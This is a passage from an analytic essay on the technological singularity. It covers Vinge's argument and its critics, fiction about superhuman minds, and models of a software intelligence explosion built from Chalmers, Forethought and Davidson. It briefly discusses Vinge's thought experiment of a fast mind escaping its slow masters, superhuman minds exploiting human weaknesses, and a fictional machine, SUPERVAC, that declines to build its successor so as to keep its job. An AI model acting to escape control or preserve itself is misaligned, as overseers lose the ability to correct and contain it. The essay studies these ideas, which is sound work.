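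On the next page, Ulam says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its values are known, but it cannot assign a value at an essential singularity. Ulam doesn't connect the two remarks, so the link may be a coincidence. He adds that von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War were mostly right, but that the new calamity he expected soon after the war never came.

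### Superhumanity as the essence

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, as he recalled in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. The dictionary's earliest printed example is from his short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and compared the resulting change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", because nobody can see inside one.

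Vinge presented his full argument ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) distinguished his idea from what he took to be von Neumann's notion of normal progress. In the 2001 interview he conceded that both of them expected the situation to become unknowable. Von Neumann thought very advanced technology would cause this, while Vinge thought the cause would be something smarter than human beings.

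The disagreement matters most if superhuman minds never arrive. On von Neumann's version, ordinary invention could still carry history past the point where anyone understands it. Vinge expected progress to end in that case. Each generation of computer hardware is harder to design than the last, and he thought performance would level off in the early 2000s if machines could not take over the design work. People would enjoy an abundance of technology that they never properly absorbed, and the period would look like a golden age.

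### The story that nobody could write

Vinge met the problem as a writer long before he named it. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee surgically given human-level intelligence and a wireless link to his brain. In a review, The Alexandrian says the story contains the whole idea of the singularity, including the conclusion that a superhuman intellect would be incomprehensible. That seems generous, because although the link may give Norman access to more information than any person could remember, a human author can still imagine a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence.

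Raising a human being by the same amount is harder. Vinge proposed a story about a person with amplified intelligence to John W. Campbell, by then a celebrated editor. According to *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a short online essay, Campbell replied that Vinge couldn't write it, and neither could he or anyone else. The remark is secondhand, so its wording is uncertain. If Campbell did say it, he knew the difficulty from his own story "The Last Evolution", where he stayed silent about the force-beings.

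Campbell's verdict was too sweeping, because Daniel Keyes had already published "Flowers for Algernon" in 1959. Its narrator has an operation that raises his intelligence until he surpasses the scientists who arranged it. Authors can seem cleverer than they are because they can spend a week on a reply that a character makes in a second, look things up, and know how the plot ends. A novelist who spends 2,000 hours on a one-hour conversation is, in effect, thinking 2,000 times faster than the characters.

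This trick imitates what Vinge calls "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, and extra time does not help an author invent one. Vinge asks readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was limited to the weak kind.

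An author can also state a result and leave out the method. Campbell does not explain how the golden globe turns a flagship inside out, and the story still works. But nobody can write the strongly superhuman reasoning that leads from the problem to the result.

Vinge thought science fiction writers were perhaps the first people to feel the singularity's effects. Those who extrapolated carefully from real technology ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed godlike beings millions of years ahead, but now their reasoning led to the unknowable within a lifetime. Even travel between the planets seemed to belong to a posthuman age. In *Omni* he had suggested that a writer who wanted to set a comprehensible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress.

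In a 2012 lecture that Hipple quotes, Vinge gave a more ordinary reason for the writers' trouble. He said many readers expected the Singularity and did not find a future without it realistic, so the effect was real "whether or not the Singularity actually happens".

In his own novels, Vinge found ways to avoid describing life beyond the singularity. *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) uses stasis fields, inside which no time passes. Its characters are in stasis during the period when, according to SF Encyclopedia, the novel implies that the human singularity took place. The event happens off the page, and the people who missed it can only guess what it was. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), physical conditions differ between zones of the galaxy, and minds far above the human level can exist only in the outermost one. This let Vinge set adventures in the other zones, among characters readers could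 understand.

### From superhuman minds to an unknowable future

Vinge's argument in the 1993 paper and the later interview goes roughly like this:

1. Technology will produce minds more intelligent than people.
2. These minds will drive progress, and progress will become much faster. Natural selection tests ideas by letting animals live or die. People can test many ideas in their heads, thousands of times faster, and machines will run such tests faster still.
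3. Progress will include the creation of yet more intelligent minds, over shorter and shorter periods.
4. New inventions will then come from minds whose thinking people cannot follow.
5. Human models of the future will therefore fail.

The third step is Good's intelligence explosion, but the conclusion does not require it, because a single superhuman mind would be enough for the fourth step.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, wanting the argument properly examined, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and 13 did (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list. In the selected posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson objected to the second step. He argued that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and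 that computer processors had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney answered that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference. That is possible, but it would excuse almost any lack of evidence.

During the debate Vinge reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point is a much weaker claim than his 1983 image of an impenetrable black hole. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

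Hanson was right that the modest version has little content, because it would be hard to disprove. Vinge did not keep to the bold version, which has much more. In the 1993 paper he declares that people must discard their old models, then predicts minds that merge, copy parts of themselves and communicate at very high speed. He also discusses human extinction and the possible treatment of those who survive. He was quite cheerful about this inconsistency, and told the email list that he liked to speculate, usually after admitting that he shouldn't.

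The bold version rests mainly on comparisons with animals. If superhuman minds are to people as people are to goldfish or insects, people can presumably understand about as much of what is coming as an insect understands of human society. Finney found that this comparison proves less than it seems to. An insect has no understanding in the human sense, but its instincts contain a working model of the world. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done very well around people while knowing nothing about them. Finney argued that people might likewise predict simple facts about posthumans without ever understanding their thoughts.

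Finney's examples, however, are the insects that survived. Insects whose only meadow was ploughed had the same sort of instincts, but their model could not predict the ploughing because nothing in it corresponded to farming. The surviving species also took many generations and countless deaths to adapt. Finney has shown that a lesser mind can predict some of a greater mind's behaviour, but not that it can predict the part that matters most to the lesser mind.

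Another participant, Michael Lorrey, proposed that the singularity is only a horizon, which people will never reach because they will see further as they become more intelligent. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would regard it that way, but he thought the word "horizon" made the change sound like earlier ones, which the human mind was flexible enough to absorb. He compared it instead with the development of a four-celled embryo into a child. One might say that the embryo has merely been enhanced, but it is odd to describe the child as an embryo that can see further.

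Damien Sullivan argued in the same debate that the singularity had already happened. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, which suggests that companies and markets already do things too complicated for any individual mind. This is a good reply to the claim that incomprehensible technology must come from a superhuman individual. But engineers understand each part of a 747 and can explain it to their colleagues, while Vinge's fourth step concerns inventions that no group of people could understand, however well they divided the work.

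### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Chess is a better test of the fifth step than goldfish, because both sides play the same game. As with Deep Blue, a spectator can know the likely winner without knowing the next move. For example, a club player who guesses half of a grandmaster's moves correctly has about one chance in a trillion of guessing forty in a row, but can be almost certain that the grandmaster will beat a beginner.

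*Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, names this state of mind after Vinge. As a program becomes more capable, an onlooker becomes less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the final outcome. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games, is an extreme case. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical contest in which all the world's grandmasters together choose one move a day against AlphaZero. The writer would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the grandmasters won one, and few people who follow chess would bet against him.

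Vinge made a forecast of this kind. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. In five minutes of the masters' time, the prisoner has more than nine years to plan. Vinge says there is little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He can predict the escape without saying what the advice would be, even though the prisoner stands for a kind of mind that he elsewhere calls unknowable.

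The forecasts work only if the forecaster knows what an agent wants and the agent faces a weaker opponent. The club player knows that the grandmaster wants to win, and Vinge assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. If the prisoner were content, the prediction would fail. People who built a superhuman machine might not know what it wanted, just as F-2 did not know what the white globe would do. When two grandmasters meet, the onlooker can predict neither the result nor the moves, and the same would be true of two superhuman machines with opposing goals.

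Chess also limits what a clever player can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a beginner cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows it will not reach out and knock over the board. There is no such guarantee outside the game, where a superhuman mind might use physical effects or human weaknesses that nobody had thought of as moves.

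A correct forecast of the result can still leave out a great deal. Someone who correctly predicts that White will win a chess game may not know which white pieces will be left at the end. This hardly matters to a spectator, but people living through a singularity would be more like the pieces, and the forecast could leave out whether they survive.

The limit would apply to machines too. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, considers an agent that builds a cleverer successor. The agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will sense, think or do. If it could work that out in advance, it would usually have little need for the successor. Without that knowledge, it would have to judge the design on more general grounds, such as what the successor will try to achieve.

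A cleverer agent's methods are therefore unpredictable, so Vinge's fourth step is sound, but the fifth does not follow from it. How well people can predict events after superhuman minds arrive depends on what they know about those minds' goals and the balance of power between them. If they know neither, the future may be as opaque as Vinge thought, but because they lack those particular facts, not because intelligence has passed some critical level.

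### Four routes and a window

Vinge did not assume that the superhuman mind would be a machine. His 1993 paper lists four ways in which it might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
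- Biologists improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge used "intelligence amplification" for approaches that build on human minds. He thought they were probably easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested allowing teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, and developing electronic links to the brain. Even 100 bits a second would help stroke victims, and a connection through the optic nerve might carry a million. He had hoped that these approaches would be safer than AI but became unsure. Amplifying individuals might create a "rather sinister elite" with instincts inherited from millions of years of deadly competition, while a mind built from nothing might be gentler.

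Who would lose the ability to predict the future depends on how superhuman intelligence arises. If machines become superhuman by themselves, no human will be able to predict what follows. If some people amplify their own minds, they may still be able to plan ahead when others no longer can.

Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which all the routes to superhuman intelligence except biology largely depend. Charles Platt had told him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the last thirty years. To avoid setting another moving deadline, Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

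The window closely matches an estimate Vinge reports from an August 1992 workshop, where most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, the first gap would close in about 20 years and the second in about 66, around 2058. Vinge accepted that he might be wrong if the larger figure was right. He also expected many false starts in the software, so that thinking machines would come only after the hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain, which makes 2030 look rather early even on the majority's estimate.

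Vinge's 1993 paper gives two deadlines. In the abstract, he predicted "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, but by the end of 2023 no one had built a machine that surpassed people at everything. He also wrote, more cautiously, that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, and that deadline remains open until the end of that year. Because he gave no probability, a miss would count against him but wouldn't show how badly calibrated he was.

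He also described symptoms to watch for in the meantime. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. When he started writing, his ideas took decades to spread. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Accelerating change would produce the same symptoms without any superhuman mind, so these symptoms cannot show which kind of singularity is coming.

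By 1998 Vinge was less definite. When asked for scenarios on the email list, he ranked a very sudden takeoff, spread across many small connected devices, as the most likely. His second most likely scenario was that there would be no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

### Fiction written after the concept

Once the idea had a name, writers could refer to it directly in their stories. In Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", published in *Analog* in April 1989, six years after Vinge's *Omni* piece, a character explains the singularity and credits it to "Vernor and Vinge". In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, the character describes technology changing so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. Superhuman minds don't come up in the passage, which makes the idea credited to Vinge much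 closer to Ulam's version.

By 1994 a contributor to the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was treating excited talk about the singularity as the symptom of an illness. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996), a character giving a speech about self-improving AI vows to control the singularity as people once learned to control fire, and assumes the audience knows the word.

Charles Stross also wrote for readers who knew about the singularity. In *Singularity Sky* (2003), he places the AI singularity well before the story begins, much as Vinge had placed his in a gap in the timeline. In *Accelerando* (2005), a novel assembled from earlier stories, he tries to show it as it happens. The solar system becomes a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computers around the sun, powered by its energy. Stross's characters copy themselves into computers and come back from the dead, but SF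 Encyclopedia notes that they keep their essential humanity and witness the great changes from outside.

The encyclopedia compares them with characters in several earlier works, including the people of low intelligence in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954). Anderson needed such characters because nearly everyone else in his novel has become a genius. Half a century later, Stross could draw on Vinge's theory of why superhuman minds are so hard to write about, and he used much the same solution as Anderson.

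## From argument to measurable model

In *Accelerando*, Stross can turn the solar system into a computer at whatever speed the plot requires. Campbell's machines finish F-1 in a day, and he never has to explain how much cleverer it is than they are. Someone who claims that real machines could do this has to supply what the stories leave out, including a scale for comparing machines, the size of each gain, the time it takes, and a list of what stays fixed in the meantime. Good's 1965 paper supplied almost none of this. In 2010 Chalmers restated Good's argument in a way that exposed its weakest premise, and by 2025 researchers were trying to quantify that premise.

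### Chalmers's premises and their exceptions

Chalmers builds his argument on the three levels described earlier: AI (human level), AI+ (above any human) and AI++ (superintelligence). It has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The argument concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so even a long delay would not refute the argument. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters".

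Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that such an emulation would count as AI. He also argues that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, human designers should be able to produce it much faster. In his later reply to critics, he gave this second argument less weight because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve extremely rarely, and that anyone who asks how often it evolves must live somewhere it did. For emulation, he allowed the rest of this century for simulating brain cells, another century for any remaining structure, and a third for a body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were rough, intuitive estimates.

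The second premise depends on whether engineers can extend the method that first produces AI. Human reproduction reliably makes human-level minds, but they can't easily extend it to make cleverer ones. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Programmers, however, can nearly always improve a program and can usually improve a learning method. McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that the second premise requires only a small extension, from the human level to just above it.

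A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motives, such as that of Granholm's SUPERVAC, which could design its successor but prefers to keep its job. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle. He discussed one of them, a government ban, with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the United States would not impose a ban, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build such systems first.

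Chalmers doesn't count every obstacle to a singularity as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be nearly empty. A machine too stupid to improve on its own design, for example, is a counterexample to the argument, not a defeater. But he concedes in a footnote that the distinction is blurry and that a shortage of resources could count as either. A shortage of computing power is now one of the main objections to an intelligence explosion, and a critic who raises it may be denying a premise or only describing an exception that Chalmers already allows.

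### A minimum gain at every step

For the third premise, Chalmers calls the first machine above the human level AI₁ and whoever or whatever created it AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and every later machine in the series must exceed its creator by at least δ.

This minimum rules out the shrinking gains that McDermott (2012) raised as an objection in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*. If the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the total improvement over all generations is only about 21 per cent. But someone still has to show that every machine can build a successor that meets the minimum.

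Even a fixed minimum doesn't guarantee superintelligence if the scale is badly chosen. Chalmers therefore suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Multiplying intelligence by 100 takes 49 generations if each gains 10 per cent, or 463 if each gains 1 per cent. The gains need not continue for ever, so an upper limit on intelligence would be an objection only if it were below 100 times the human level.

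The argument's key assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good left this premise out. Chalmers supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in their design abilities led to the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing of importance.

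One exceptional designer is weak evidence for a law about all designers. Turing also built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers, who deserve some of the credit. And the comparison shows only that a better designer can achieve something new, not that the next equal step in ability would achieve as much again, as the thesis requires.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley pointed out to Chalmers that Good's argument could also be applied to teaching. A superteacher would be better than anyone at teaching teachers, so there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects one, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain may limit the gains. Machine design may well be different, but the form of the argument cannot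 establish that, so researchers have to find out how large the gains are.

Turning the singularity argument into a measurable model requires choosing what to measure. Chalmers points out that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Because some people doubt that there is a single quantity called intelligence, he also offers a version based on any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. If better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming, that ability can grow explosively. Whether other abilities grow explosively too depends on how closely they follow it. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

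### Infinitely many generations in four years

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if machines designed their own faster processors. Chalmers combines this with Good's loop. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor, which thinks twice as fast and is 10 per cent more intelligent. In calendar time, the first design takes two years, the next one year, and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many generations fit into four years.

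| Designs completed | Thinking speed | Intelligence | Time left before the four years end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.1 times | 2 years |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 2.6 times | 34 hours |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 6.7 times | 2 minutes |
| 49 | About 560 trillion times | 107 times | 0.2 microseconds |

Intelligence increases far less than speed. When the machine passes the hundredfold mark, a new design takes about 0.2 microseconds. Light travels less than 70 metres in that time, so a signal could not cross a large data centre. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process before it reached infinity, but he thinks it could still go far beyond the human level.

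On his own assumptions, he is right that infinity is not essential. If the speed stops doubling after ten generations, every later design takes about 17 hours, and the forty-ninth machine is ready less than a month after the original four years end. The model no longer has a finite-time singularity, but people living through the change would hardly notice the difference.

A fixed delay makes a much bigger difference. If each new machine also has to spend two months in training, however fast its designer thinks, 49 generations add more than eight years, and the hundredfold machine arrives after about twelve years instead of four. Chalmers's example omits this delay because it measures all work in thinking time.

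### One equation, three endings

A growth equation can describe all these cases without following individual machines. Let S be the level of AI software, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dS/dt = aS^p

Here a is the initial rate of improvement, and the exponent p determines how strongly better software speeds up further improvement. In the table, S starts at 1, a is 0.5, and time is in years.

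| p | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4 | 41 per cent longer than the last |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 | As long as the last |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | Infinite | 29 per cent less time than the last |

In the first row, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer. The second row is ordinary exponential growth, like Kurzweil's lily pads, and the third is a finite-time singularity. Any exponent above 1 leads to infinity in finite time, but with p = 1.01 and the same starting pace, it would take 200 years.

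The three rows barely differ after one year. A measurement of 1.65 with a 10 per cent error either way would fit all of them. Better measurement wouldn't identify the exponent either, because nobody knows *a* in advance. If the software stands at exactly 1.65 after the first year, a forecaster can make any of the three exponents fit perfectly by adjusting *a*. The forecast for year four is then 4.6, 7.4 or about 77, depending on the exponent, and in the last case the model reaches infinity about six months later.

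A steep curve in the early data therefore cannot show how growth will continue. Determining that requires a longer run of data or an independent reason for choosing p.

### Why the difficulty of research decides the outcome

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy model of AI systems improving their own software. In the model, all progress consists of research papers, and each AI system writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two systems instead of one. Together, the two systems write papers twice as fast, but the easiest discoveries have already been made, so the next doubling may take more than two papers.

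| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Infinite after 4 months |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | Infinite after 8 months |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 6, 18, 54 … | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | Slower and slower |

The top row is Chalmers's speed example with months in place of years. It reaches infinity so quickly because improvements never get harder to find. In the second row, improvements do get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so progress still accelerates. The turning point comes when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

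Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. It is about 1.7 in the second row and about 0.6 in the bottom row. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

In its simplest form, this model leads directly to the growth equation. Let E be the total research effort so far, and suppose that software grows as S = E^r. Once AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S, because better software means more or better researchers. The rate of improvement is then proportional to E^(r − 1) × S. Since E = S^(1/r), this is the same as S^(2 − 1/r), and so

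p = 2 − 1/r

The exponents 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the earlier table correspond to r values of two-thirds, 1 and 2. As r grows without limit, p approaches 2, the case in which no discovery is harder than the last.

Researchers can estimate r without waiting for an intelligence explosion. Humans already improve AI software, so researchers can compare the growth of that effort with the growth of the results. The toy model therefore turns an argument about hypothetical machines into a question about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

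### Infinitely many people in 2020

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the human population as an example of r above 1. More people could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm it, so twice as many people produced more than twice as much food. By the paper's rounded figures, the population took 660 years to double from 400 million to 800 million, which it reached in 1760. The next doubling took 140 years, and the one after that took 60, bringing the total to 3.2 billion in 1960.

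A forecaster in 1960 might have assumed that each further doubling of the population would take half as long as the one before, which would have looked cautious given the earlier doublings. The next doublings would then have taken 30 years, 15 years, seven and a half years, and so on. The whole series adds up to 60 years, so the population would have become infinite in 2020.

The next doubling took about 40 years, which was longer than forecast but shorter than the previous doubling, and the population was still finite after 2020. The forecaster would have had more than eight centuries of data, and the mechanism that Davidson and colleagues describe was real. But the formula had no term for how many children people wanted, or for anything else that might stop each generation from growing as the last one had.

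Davidson and colleagues expect the same of any accelerating process. As it approaches a limit, r falls below 1 and growth slows, so the curve forms an S. An infinity in the equation is best understood as a sign that the equation omits something. The equation may still describe the years before that point quite well, as Chalmers's example does when the speed is capped.

### What the estimates of r depend on

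Estimating r requires a unit of software progress. Forethought counts a doubling when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of a system, or when an improvement in the system's capability helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. The number of copies is fairly easy to measure, but measuring capability this way requires a judgement about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

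The estimates come from comparing growth rates. Across algorithms in general, for example, the median improvement in efficiency on problems with large datasets was about 28 per cent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, though Forethought warns that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable. A headcount is a poor measure of effort if the average researcher has become better or worse over time.

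Forethought gives most weight to an analysis of image recognition by the research organisation Epoch AI, which put r at 1.4. The uncertainty range was 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate, from a field with unusually good data, does not rule out a value below 1. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

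After adding an allowance for gains that these figures miss, Forethought estimated a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the amount of hardware stays fixed. In the simple growth equation, this corresponds to a range from p = 0 to p = 1.5. With the starting values used above, after four years software would have tripled at the low end of that range and become infinite at the high end.

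Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, settled on a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reached it by adjusting Epoch's figure five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Value of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers improve systems after the main training run | 4 |
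| Researchers get no additional computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Researchers cannot make easy discoveries at new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and several are judgement calls. In the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden multiply by 2. Small experiments in machine learning suggested about 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 would have given a final value of about 1.0, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, and using 2.5 would have given 1.5.

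The 1.2 figure therefore does not establish that software progress will accelerate. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of acceleration after full automation at about 60 per cent, and Davidson put it at about 50 per cent in a paper with Hadshar and MacAskill. That estimate reflects the evidence reasonably well, and is much lower than the certainty implied by Good's "unquestionably".

### Thinking without more computers

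The largest dispute is over computing power. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and the number of chips available for this has risen enormously in recent decades. Some of the progress credited to human researchers may be due to the additional chips. If AI systems multiplied the number of researchers without adding hardware, each researcher would have fewer chips to use.

Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 4 to 3 for this reason. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a much larger correction. On its assumptions, computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the input to research, and allowing for this cuts the effective returns by about two-thirds, to below 1. Replacing Davidson and Houlden's correction with this one, while keeping their other steps unchanged, would lower their final estimate to about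 0.5.

Forethought gives several reasons why AI researchers might cope with fixed hardware. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. A large supply of patient researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment begins and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

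The GPT-4 example shows only that a developer can predict how a known method will perform when scaled up. A researcher looking for a new method has a harder problem, because an idea that fails on a small system might still succeed on a large one. If the most valuable discoveries work only on large systems, extra thought will not make up for a lack of hardware.

The estimates also assume that more research labour can always make up for less computing power, and vice versa, with diminishing returns. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, if labour has a weight of one half, a hundred times as much labour produces ten times as much research from the same chips. If labour and chips were instead needed in nearly fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, a hundred times as much labour would produce almost no extra research. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this assumption is important.

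Training time is a separate obstacle. The most powerful systems have needed months of training, and if every generation needs the same time, progress cannot become arbitrarily fast. Forethought answers that developers could use some of their gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. This would remove the fixed delay that lengthens Chalmers's example from four years to twelve. But gains used to shorten training can't also make the system more capable, so the explosion would still happen later.

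### Adding a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden replace the infinity in their equation with a ceiling. They start their simulation when AI can do all the work of AI researchers and keep the amount of hardware fixed from then on. Each time the software doubles, r falls by a constant amount, until it reaches zero at the highest level the hardware can support. They guess that this level is six to sixteen factors of ten above the starting point.

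If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after only a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. Progress accelerates until then and slows afterwards, though the software may keep improving for a long time. This calculation assumes for convenience that r falls evenly, which Davidson and Houlden say could be too aggressive or too conservative.

The acceleration is also gentler than the simple formula suggests, because that formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Davidson and Houlden's typical values allow for duplicated work and limited hardware, so doubling the workforce speeds up research by only about 23 per cent. An r of 1.2 then corresponds to an exponent of 1.05 at the start, compared with 1.17 in the simple version, and each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before. If r stayed at 1.2, progress would still reach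 infinity, but only after about 29 times as long as the first doubling took.

With acceleration this slight, much depends on how fast progress is at the start. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Part of their evidence is a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly how much faster overall AI progress would become, the researchers gave an average of about 5 times. When they considered each source of improvement separately, their average for the same scenario rose to about 14.

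Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values and estimated a 60 per cent chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress in one year. They measured this against the recent pace, which includes gains from growing computing power. It took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, to ChatGPT. They put the chance of more than ten years' progress in one year at about 20 per cent, and did not expect thirty years' progress without a major change in how AI works.

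These results lie between those of earlier writers. According to Davidson and Houlden, Bostrom found a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks plausible, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last for more than one factor of ten. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. The model's percentages depend on their beliefs about r, the ceiling and the initial speed, so someone with different beliefs would get different percentages from the same equations.

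### Fast progress without an explosion

An r below 1 would rule out a self-sustaining explosion in software, but progress could still be fast at first. Forethought considers an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet the software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. With an r of 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19 days, then 12, then less than 8, and the modeled software level would become infinite within three months if nothing intervened.

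After the first month the two cases look identical. The table of exponents has the same difficulty, but here even the slower case may be too fast for governments or companies to respond to. The initial speed therefore matters to anyone worried about sudden change, as does whether r is above 1.

Software is also only one of the three feedback loops described earlier. Davidson and colleagues estimate that r is around 4 for research into chip technology, then lower this figure because some experts think that chips are approaching their physical limits. They also expect r to be above 1 for chip production by robots, because twice as many robots could build twice as many factories and might also improve the robots. They estimate a 65 per cent chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate on its own, and an 80 per cent chance for the chip production loop. In their model, the values of r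 add up when loops run together, and they estimate a chance of about 90 per cent that the three loops combined would accelerate.

These figures come from a rough research note and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The three estimates could also all be wrong for the same reason. If greater intelligence helped little with research, for example because most of the time goes on waiting for physical tests, all three loops would be weaker. The loops most likely to accelerate are the ones that depend on factories, so the likelier explosions would also take longer to begin.

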